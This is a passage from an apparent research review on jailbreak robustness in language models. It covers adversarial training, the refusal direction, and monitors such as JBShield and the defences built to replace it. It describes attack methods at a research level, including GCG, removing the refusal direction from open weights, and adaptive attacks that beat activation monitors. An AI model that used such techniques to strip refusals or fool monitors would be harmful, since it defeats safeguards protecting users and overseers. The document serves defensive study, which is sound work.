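RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with a standard set of four attacks under the same limit of 8. The top CIFAR-10 entry is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that it still ranked first in June 2026. The table's figure for the highest ordinary accuracy is from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with undefended ones.

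| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model (Bunzel) | 99.50% | not reported |
| Undefended model on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Years of stronger attacks have barely lowered the accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' model, and very few defences in this field have held up as well. Later work raised that accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, but an attacker can still make the best model mislabel about a quarter of a set of tiny photographs by changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. That model also makes more than ten times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best undefended one, partly because robust models often use older architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of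 the same or similar architecture, the average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the pictures and the limit on the attacker.

More computing is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million synthetic images, and estimated that a typical adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They predicted from the trend across many models that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That would take 25,000 of the best processors of the time roughly 3,000 years.

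They then tested people on the attacked pictures in a small study, and the people also scored only about 90%. In roughly one picture in ten, the supposedly invisible change had altered what the picture appeared to show, so the original label no longer fitted. So even for images, the set S does not quite match what researchers meant by a harmless change.

### The set of allowed changes in text

The problem is much worse with text, because a word can't be changed by 8 parts in 255 as a pixel can. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a translation can keep the meaning and share no words with the original. The definition of a jailbreak used by Xu and colleagues allows the attacker to transform the request in any way, so S has no boundary.

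Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarial training also has a different goal for chat models. An image classifier should give the same label before and after a small change to the image, whereas a chat model should avoid harmful answers whatever prompt it receives. The prompt matters only because it might trigger such an answer. However, an engineer cannot search every possible prompt for the worst one.

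Developers therefore train against substitute attacks that they can search for. Some use prompts found by a particular attack program. Others perturb the model's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers it first converts tokens into, or its later activations, as in latent adversarial training. An algorithm can adjust these numbers gradually, as it can with pixels. But success shows only that the model resists the substitute attacks, and attackers can send other inputs.

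### Training against an attack program: R2D2

*HarmBench* (2024), a set of standard tests for attacks and defences, introduced R2D2, a method that trains a model against GCG. GCG is an automated white-box attack that searches for text the model will comply with. It took 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt, far too long to start afresh at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves them as the model changes. At each step, it picks eight prompts, runs five rounds of GCG on them and then updates the model's weights. Every 50 steps, it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

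The update combines three losses. The first is −log(1 − f(t | x)), where f(t | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with the harmful text t. This loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 90% and about 0.01 when it is 1%. The second, −log f(r | x), falls as the model becomes more likely to give a fixed refusal r. The third is the usual loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful.

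The 500 training steps took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Making eight fresh prompts for each step, 4,000 in all, would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours for the attacks alone. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model of similar size that was among the most robust then available. On a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, while a comparable model without the defence scored 6.5.

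R2D2 improved robustness to every attack tested, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG. Two Llama 2 models were still more robust on average across all the attacks, so the GCG results alone would have given the wrong ranking of the three models.

### Do larger models resist better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how robustness changes with model size and computing power in models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly used classification tasks, such as spam detection, where a program can check the answer. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time, but on spam, one model did worse than another that was over fifty times smaller. *HarmBench* likewise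 found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models, but large differences between families. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that size did not predict robustness across seven models.

During adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer attacks but used more computing overall, because each attack took much more computing to process. Their robustness also often transferred better to a new kind of attack than that of smaller models.

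Howe and colleagues then compared the compute a defender uses for adversarial training with the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the attacker's compute rose with the defender's along a line of slope less than 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the amount the attacker needs. At every model size they studied, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, large enough models would eventually favour the defender. The trend comes mainly from spam filters and similar classifiers, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks of much larger chat models.

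### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

Prompt injection gives the trainer a clearer target. A developer can mark which part of the input comes from the user and which comes from a web page or file, and the model should never obey instructions in the web page or file. To train Meta SecAlign, a model released in 2025, its developers hid an instruction in the outside material and trained the model to prefer an answer that ignored it over one that obeyed it. The rule covers every injection, but the training examples contain only some of them. In the adaptive tests described earlier, Nasr and colleagues' attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded most of the time.

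In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a different method, deliberative alignment, for models that reason in writing before they answer. It first trained the model on examples whose reasoning cites the company's written safety rules, but removed the rules from the prompts so that the model had to learn them. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model that could see the rules scored the answers. This could generalise better than copying refusals, because a model that can apply a principle might handle a trick that no example covered. The method needs no knowledge of activations or circuits, but testers have since found jailbreaks for models trained this way.

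### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: refusals with nothing around them

In May 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group, tested the safeguards built into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct harmful request. The researchers then used three simple jailbreaks and obtained harmful help 98 to 100% of the time in every area they tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. They used DeepSeek's ordinary paid service, and each jailbreak took 15 minutes to two and a half hours of effort. The model remained nearly as capable as usual while jailbroken.

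This is clear evidence that perfect refusal of plain requests is a very poor measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence about what training can achieve, because DeepSeek seems not to have tried very hard. One of the three jailbreaks had circulated on social media for the company's previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran published safety tests on several models and scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 84 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, compared with 98 for two other models with downloadable weights. Ubicloud's company blog is a weak source, and the tests were static. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.5 on Ubicloud's jailbreak tests, but FAR.AI still jailbroke it almost every time.

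Models from other companies hold up far better, but not through training alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models in July 2026. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost above $14,000. It credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, which include filters and monitors as well as refusal training. It also argues that fixing the weaker models needs no scientific breakthrough, because every weakness it found has a known defence.

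The gap between companies thus largely reflects differences in effort, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much of the better models' strength comes from trained refusals. Measuring that would require removing the outer layers from one of those models and running the same attacks. The DeepSeek result shows only that one company's refusals failed without outer layers, not how much improved training could help.

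### Can training handle attacks it has not seen?

Some researchers argue that behavioural training can never generalise to new types of attack, because it teaches a model to recognise examples rather than what they have in common. The best evidence for and against this comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta chat model, in several ways and attacked each version with the same methods. The last column of the table shows how often the model helped with harmless requests, many of which only sound dangerous. The other columns show attack success rates.

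| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Embeddings plus attack prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Generated prompts and perturbed embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

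The second row shows that training can generalise. That model had trained only on perturbed embeddings, which are not text, yet it resisted three kinds of text attack far better than the original model did. But a fourth attack, Inpainting, succeeded 88% of the time. Its prompts read like natural language, and many work on several models. A developer who had tested only the first three attacks would have thought the problem was almost solved.

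Hu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, adds prompts from a text generator that can work backwards from a harmful answer to requests that might lead to it. The chance that at least one attack works fell to 36%, and to 18% on a larger model. These figures are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look, because the Inpainting attack writes its prompts with the same technique, so the model had already been trained on that kind of attack, though for other harmful requests. The method also made the model noticeably more likely to refuse harmless questions, while scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

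*AttentionSwitch* (2026) offers stronger evidence of generalisation. The method learns which of a model's attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, to strengthen or weaken, without relying on any explanation of what those heads do. Trained only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two kinds of jailbreak to the training raised this only to 96.58%. It wrongly refused about 10% of requests in a test of excessive caution. Inpainting also shows that a high average can hide poor results against a new kind of attack.

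Acting on a model's internals is not enough to make it robust to jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, which train a model's internal states directly, and the Inpainting attack succeeded against them 92% of the time.

Robustness seems to depend most on how well the training examples cover the prompts that attackers might use. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts for each harmful request from 1 to 16, Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 prompts most likely to draw out a harmful answer gave 78% robustness, while training on the 16 least likely gave 39%, less than training on a single good prompt.

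They also proved a bound on the error that imperfect coverage can cause. If the generator's prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on average, and the loss never exceeds M, the average loss measured in training is within 2Mε of the true average. But the bound applies to averages over natural prompts. An attacker who finds one rare prompt that always works can use it every time, even though that prompt hardly affects the average.

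A developer who relies on the coverage of adversarial training has to guess where the gaps are or wait for an attacker to find them. Knowing how a model comes to refuse might reveal some gaps earlier. Refusal feature adversarial training already uses a little of that knowledge. It removes an internal signal linked to refusal during training, so that the model learns to refuse without depending on that signal.

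## The refusal direction and other internal explanations of jailbreaks

A defence could stop many unfamiliar jailbreaks if they all interfered with the same part of a model, much as many buffer overflows overwrite the return address. The refusal direction is the best candidate so far. Researchers found it by studying models' internals, and several teams then built defences on it, which makes it the strongest example of mechanistic understanding leading to protection.

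### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, they recorded the activations for the template tokens, a few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the user's text to mark where the model's turn begins. For each layer and token position, they averaged the activations over each group of prompts and subtracted one mean from the other:

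r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

This gave them many candidate directions for each model. They kept the one that controlled refusal best on a further 32 prompts of each kind.

Real activation lists have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives r = (3, 4). The length of r is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

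To remove this direction from an activation x, researchers subtract the projection of x onto r̂:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For x = (4, 7), r̂ · x is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which has no component along r̂. The harmless activation (1, 3) ends up at the same point, so these two numbers no longer distinguish the two prompts. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions still differ, so the activations still represent what the user asked. Adding r instead turns the harmless (1, 3) into the harmful (4, 7).

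When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely affected most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score on a general knowledge test went from 79.9% to 79.8%, although its score on a test of truthfulness fell by 2.3 points.

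The tests showed that the direction plays a causal role in refusal, but they did not explain the mechanism. The researchers were unsure what the direction meant and said it might represent harm or danger. They also examined only one jailbreak, on the smallest of the 13 models, and found that it greatly weakened the signal along the refusal direction. Several attention heads that normally carry information from the request drew on other text instead.

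Attackers who have the weights can use the same knowledge to remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing.

### What the direction represents

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that many directions control refusal, not just one. They searched for directions with an optimisation algorithm, whereas Arditi's team had averaged activations. The directions they found form cones. If b₁ and b₂ are two edges of a cone, every mixture λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently of one another. Two directions at right angles can still interact because later layers mix them, so the team looked for pairs in which removing one direction left the other unaffected. If refusal has several independent causes, a monitor that watches only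 one may miss an attack on another.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions resembled one another most. Yet strengthening any of these directions produced the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing harmless requests. A single direction therefore describes the model's internals poorly but controls refusal fairly well.

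Zhao, Huang and colleagues made a more important correction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token after it. Activations at the first position grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it, while those at the second grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. They then computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction.

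Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A reader of the team's online post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team agreed that the refusal direction may do something shallow, such as prompting the words models use when they refuse.

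Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A defender can therefore read the harmfulness signal instead of relying on the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that does this and tested it on Qwen2 with persuasion-based jailbreaks. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, these jailbreaks were designed to fool the chat model and had not been tuned against the monitor.

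### ReFAT: training a model to refuse without the signal

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) based a training method, ReFAT, on the refusal direction. They first checked whether different attacks affect this direction in the same way. For three models and four attack methods, they compared the activations for each harmful request with those for a successful jailbreak of the same request. On average, every method moved the activations partly in the direction opposite to the refusal direction.

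To test whether this movement mattered, they reran the jailbreaks with the component along r̂ reset to its average for the original harmful requests. In the two-number example, that average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. The reset effectively disabled all four attacks, which is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the similarity in direction.

ReFAT replaces the compute-intensive search of ordinary adversarial training with one known perturbation, removing the refusal direction from the model's activations. During training, it does this for a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. Because the direction changes as the weights change, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs with the direction left in place.

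The table gives attack success rates before and after ReFAT. In the last column, the attacker has white-box access and removes the refusal direction.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written jailbreaks | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 2.1% → 0.9% | 7.1% → 5.5% | 53.3% → 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% → 16.6% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 85.6% → 21.1% |
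| Gemma 7B | 61.4% → 11.6% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 13.0% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

Training on the same data without removing the direction protected the models much less. Averaged over the four kinds of jailbreak prompt, attacks succeeded about 17% of the time on Llama, 42% on Mistral and 26% on Gemma, compared with 8%, 18% and 9% for ReFAT. Knowing the direction therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement. Another method, which searches for harmful perturbations of the embeddings without using any information about refusal, reached 9%, 27% and 12%. ReFAT was clearly more robust than this method on Mistral, but only slightly more robust on the other two models.

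ReFAT also needed far less computation. Each training step took 1.5 forward passes, in which the model processes text, and one backward pass, in which the training algorithm works out how to change the model. The embedding method needed 11 of each, and R2D2, which trains against GCG, needed 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT used about 1,700 times less computation than R2D2, which is the ratio of forward passes. If both kinds of pass count equally, the ratio is about 1,000.

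The models lost little ability. Llama scored 65.2% on a general knowledge test, down from 65.9%, and answered slightly more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mistral answered 88.4% of those requests, down from 92.4%.

Yu and colleagues argued that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could find. They compared it with 99 random directions and found that refusal directions from the last few layers did close to the most damage. This is a weak test because nearly every random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has little to do with refusal. The comparison shows that the refusal direction matters, but it does not rule out a more damaging perturbation.

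GCG could still jailbreak the trained Llama model, often by getting it to switch to another language or to slang. The researchers attributed this to computing the direction from ordinary English requests, and proposed using more varied ones. Their account of how the defence works at least gave them a place to look for the weakness.

The account may have been partly wrong. Yu and colleagues measured their "refusal feature" at the last token of the user's turn, close to where Zhao's team found harmfulness represented, so they may have been removing a harmfulness signal, at least in part. ReFAT would work either way, because it needs a direction that the model relies on, whatever that direction means.

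### HARC: connecting harmfulness to refusal

The distinction between the harmfulness and refusal signals led to another defence. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three known jailbreak methods. Role-play left the harmfulness signal high and lowered the refusal signal. Rewording requests lowered the harmfulness signal and left the refusal signal high. Presenting requests as programming tasks lowered both. After the model had already started writing a harmful answer, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for the first two methods and more weakly for the third.

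HARC trains the model so that the two signals rise together. It measures each signal as the cosine similarity between the activations and the relevant direction, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the two similarities and m is the level they should reach. If m were 0.5, a prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4, and training would push up the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises either signal for rising above zero. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model recognises harm only after it has begun to write. Further terms train the model to word its refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

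Across four jailbreak methods, the average success rate fell from 43% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Few jailbreak defences make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests, but the share refused on one standard test of excessive caution fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen.

After the training, the programming-task jailbreak still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama, down from 35%. Chua and colleagues explain that the training strengthens an existing harmfulness signal, and this jailbreak leaves almost no signal to strengthen. Such an explanation is useful because it shows where and why the defence is weak, even though it doesn't remove the weakness.

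It is less clear how much the explanation contributed to the gains. Versions of HARC that trained only on the prompt, or only on the answer, reduced attacks about as much on average as the full method, so the discovery that the signal returns during the answer helped mainly with false refusals. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reached 16% on Llama and 26% on Qwen, but HARC also includes a term that preserves the original model's behaviour, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation.

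HARC has not been tested against an adaptive attack, which Chua and colleagues say is necessary before anyone makes strong claims about using it. They did test it against an attacker who can retrain the model, and retraining on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the defence.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Outsiders did run the adaptive test on *JBShield* (2025), which monitors a model's activations without retraining it. The monitor scores each prompt along a "toxic" direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" direction, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts. It flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. A companion component strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal to steer the model back towards refusal.

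JBShield's developers tested it with three kinds of adaptive attack and reported exceptional robustness, including a 0% success rate for a GCG-based attack on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, then designed a stronger attack with white-box access to both the model and the monitor. Across five set-ups on Llama 3 8B, this attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the best set-up.

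These percentages leave out prompts for which the attack's search found no candidate. In the best set-up, the search found one for 88 of 100 prompts, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the 100. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated the monitor with different numbers of example prompts, the success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so an unlucky choice of examples does not explain the failure. The companion component helped, but the attack still succeeded up to 38% of the time against it.

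JBShield's developers tested it against adaptive attacks, not only old jailbreaks, but their attacks were weaker than the ones that came later. Knowing two directions inside the model also did not protect them from a flaw in how they combined the two scores. JBShield requires both scores to be high, so an attacker can escape it by lowering either one. It also reads each score at a single layer.

Derya and Sunar used this diagnosis to build a replacement. They noticed that successful jailbreaks followed a pattern across layers that neither ordinary harmless prompts nor ordinary harmful prompts showed. At one layer, the jailbreaks' similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero, between the values for the two kinds of ordinary prompt. Deeper in the model, it moved towards the values for harmful prompts.

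Their monitor, Representation Trajectory Verification, measures the similarity at three layers and at the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then compares these numbers with those for 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the mean for one group of prompts and Σ describes how the numbers vary within that group. With a single number, d would be how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. The full formula also accounts for correlations between the numbers. The monitor flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It lets plainly harmful prompts through because the model already refuses them.

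When set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the new monitor caught all 164 jailbreaks from the attack that had beaten JBShield. When set to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them. Derya and Sunar then attacked their own monitor with full knowledge of its design and settings. The strongest attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

They attribute the improvement to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. The attacker has to disturb the refusal signal to get a harmful answer, but has to make the signal look as it does for a harmless prompt to escape the monitor. This is the best argument in this group of studies for building a defence on a causal component. If a monitor watched a pattern that merely accompanied jailbreaks, an attacker could change the pattern without weakening the jailbreak, whereas disguising the refusal signal would remove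 part of what makes the jailbreak work.

The 7% figure comes from one model, and the same two people designed both the monitor and the attacks on it. They limited the search to 600 steps per prompt, and most attempts used nearly all of them. The successful attempts took 181 steps on average, which suggests that a longer search would find few additional attacks, though a better search method might find more. The researchers did not test an attacker who can alter the model's embeddings directly, and such attackers have beaten similar monitors.

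The new monitor also caught fewer jailbreaks than JBShield from some familiar attacks. It detected 58% of jailbreaks from PAIR, which produces fluent, natural text, while JBShield detected 77%. For AutoDAN, the figures were 72% and 97%. The comparison favours JBShield, which had seen 30 examples of each kind of attack, whereas the new monitor had seen none. But a defender cares about all of these attacks. A 5% false positive rate would also be a problem in practice.

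### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

ReFAT and the new monitor rely on the assumption that jailbreaks have something in common inside the model. Kirch, Field and Casper, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested a version of this assumption. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts on Gemma 7B from 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attempt would succeed. A linear probe was 93% accurate on attack methods included in its training. When they left one method out of training and tested the probe on it, accuracy averaged 64%, where guessing would give 50%. For some methods, the probe did worse than guessing. A small nonlinear probe averaged 59% on the same test.

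This seems to contradict the claim by Yu and colleagues that attacks share a universal mechanism. Both results could be true if different jailbreaks weaken the same refusal signal in different ways. The probes tested for patterns in the prompt that predict success, while the reset in Yu's experiment acted on the signal itself. Yu's team may also have found a common mechanism because they tested only four attack methods. In HARC's measurements, rewording requests lowered harmfulness but not refusal, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for all attacks.

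Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to defend the model, by pushing its activations towards patterns that the probes associated with failed jailbreaks. The attack success rate fell from 17% to 12% with the linear probe and to 6% with the nonlinear probe, which did not change the model's score on a general knowledge test. The probes therefore improved the model's defence, at least against the kinds of attack they were trained on. However, Kirch and colleagues did not understand what the nonlinear probe had learned, so this is closer to using an internal signal than to applying an explanation.

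Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, went further with even less understanding of the model. They identified the layers where jailbreaks and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart, and skipped those layers when a prompt looked suspicious. On a Llama model with its refusal training removed, the method blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. They caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt differ does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

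### Tracing how a jailbreak works

Other researchers have tried to trace how a jailbreak affects the parts of a model. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and worked out which words the probe's direction made more likely. The words fell into two groups, one expressing agreement and the other refusal. The researchers then measured how much each component, including each attention head, pushed the model towards either group.

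*JailbreakScope*, the later version of this work by He, Wang and colleagues, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 and covers five models and seven kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks strengthened the components that favour agreement and weakened those that favour refusal, while the activations moved towards those of safe prompts. The changes in the components and the activations were strongly correlated throughout the answer. This describes the failure in more detail than a single direction does, but *JailbreakScope* reports no defence based on it. The correlation also does not show whether the components cause the shift in the activations.

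*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applied a stronger method, activation patching, to safety classifiers. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. The study found that in four small classifiers, the effect of GCG attacks formed in early layers and then spread to the rest of the text through attention. Separate attacks relied on the same few neurons, and people could interpret what those neurons responded to.

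Of these accounts, this one comes closest to a mechanistic explanation, because it predicted new cases. The researchers used it to write readable text that fooled both the classifiers and safety monitors about ten times larger. But the successful predictions were new attacks, and the study reports no fix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used one explanation both to strengthen an attack and to weaken it.

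Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, asked why a particular jailbreak works on a particular request. Their method, LOCA, takes a request the model refuses and a jailbreak version the model answers, then searches for the smallest set of changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that restores the refusal. Each change affects one token and one feature from a sparse autoencoder, so a person can try to interpret it.

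LOCA cannot try every combination of changes, so it estimates the effect of each one. It multiplies how sensitive the model's first output token is to a feature by how much that feature differs between the two prompts. It then makes the most promising change, recalculates and repeats. On a Llama model, about six changes restored refusal on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. The important changes were mostly at the words of the request in early layers and at punctuation and template tokens in later layers. This agrees with Zhao's finding that refusal forms after the instruction ends.

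Kumar and Ahuja present LOCA as an explanation, and it would be hard to use as a defence because it needs the plain version of the request, and a defender facing a new jailbreak has only the disguised one. A developer could still use it after an attack to find out what went wrong. Whether a repair based on six changes would stop the next jailbreak depends on how much the explanations of different jailbreaks overlap, and Kumar and Ahuja designed LOCA because they expected those explanations to differ.

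The defences that gained most from internal knowledge thus used a fairly crude version of it. ReFAT and the multi-layer monitor needed a direction that affects refusal, while detailed studies of circuits have so far produced descriptions and new attacks. One reason may be that a direction is easy to put into a training loss or a monitor, whereas it is hard to tell from a list of components what to change. Another possible reason is that tracing even one behaviour through a large model takes a lot of work.

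### Could explanation get easier?

That cost would fall if Cammarata's working hypothesis is right and people can understand most neurons, the units in a layer that each compute a single number. The studies of refusal described here mostly relied on directions or sparse autoencoder features, which combine many neurons. The ICML study found a few interpretable neurons, which fits the hypothesis, but they were in small classifiers, not a large chat model.

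If the hypothesis held for the largest models, researchers might be able to label the parts of a circuit much faster. They would still have to work out how thousands of labelled neurons combine to produce a refusal, and which prompts break that process.

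## Circuit breakers: training the model's internal states

A defence can also act on activations that nobody has explained. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that their activations change sharply on harmful text and stay the same on ordinary text. The method is named after the electrical safety switch, not the circuits that interpretability researchers trace, and the team did not look for such circuits. Hendrycks was on the team, and the method is a form of representation engineering, which he and Hiscott recommend over mechanistic explanation.

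### The two losses

The method needs two collections of text. One contains harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that does not refuse. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals. During training, the model and a frozen copy of the original process the same text, and the losses compare their activations at layers 10 and 20.

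Call the original activation a and the new one a′. On harmful text, the loss is their cosine similarity, with negative values counted as zero:

L_harmful = max(0, (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖))

On ordinary text, the loss is the distance between them:

L_ordinary = ‖a − a′‖

Suppose the original activation is (4, 3). The table shows the loss for several possible new activations.

| New activation | Cosine similarity | Loss if the text is harmful | Loss if the text is ordinary |
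|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (8, 6) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 5) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−4, −3) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

On harmful text, making the activation longer, as in (8, 6), doesn't lower the loss. Turning it away from the original does, until the two are at right angles, and turning it further has no effect. On ordinary text, any change to the activation raises the loss. The loss on harmful text doesn't specify which of the many perpendicular directions the activation should take, so the model may end up refusing or writing nonsense.

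The full loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_harmful + α(t/2T) L_ordinary

where α is a constant. Training starts by concentrating almost entirely on disrupting the harmful activations, and by the last step the two losses have equal weight. Zou and colleagues needed only 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one processor.

Models that refuse well are harder to train this way, because a harmful request puts them in a refusing state instead of the state that produces harm. The researchers therefore removed the requests from some examples and kept the harmful answers. This taught the model to stop generating harmful text even after its refusal had failed.

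### Why it might stop unseen attacks

Zou and colleagues argued that harmful answers vary much less than the prompts that adversarial training has to cover. However an attacker words a request for bomb instructions, a successful attack ends with the model writing bomb instructions. If the model represents those instructions in much the same way each time, a defence that disrupts the representation should work against every prompt that leads to it. The defence can also interrupt a long answer at any token, so the attacker has to keep it from triggering until the answer is finished.

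The argument depends on the claim that the representation is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". Zou and colleagues did not establish this by studying how the model computes harmful answers. The HARC measurements described earlier only partly support the claim, because the harmfulness signal returned more weakly during answers to requests framed as programming tasks. The form of a request may therefore affect how the model represents its answer.

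### The original evaluation

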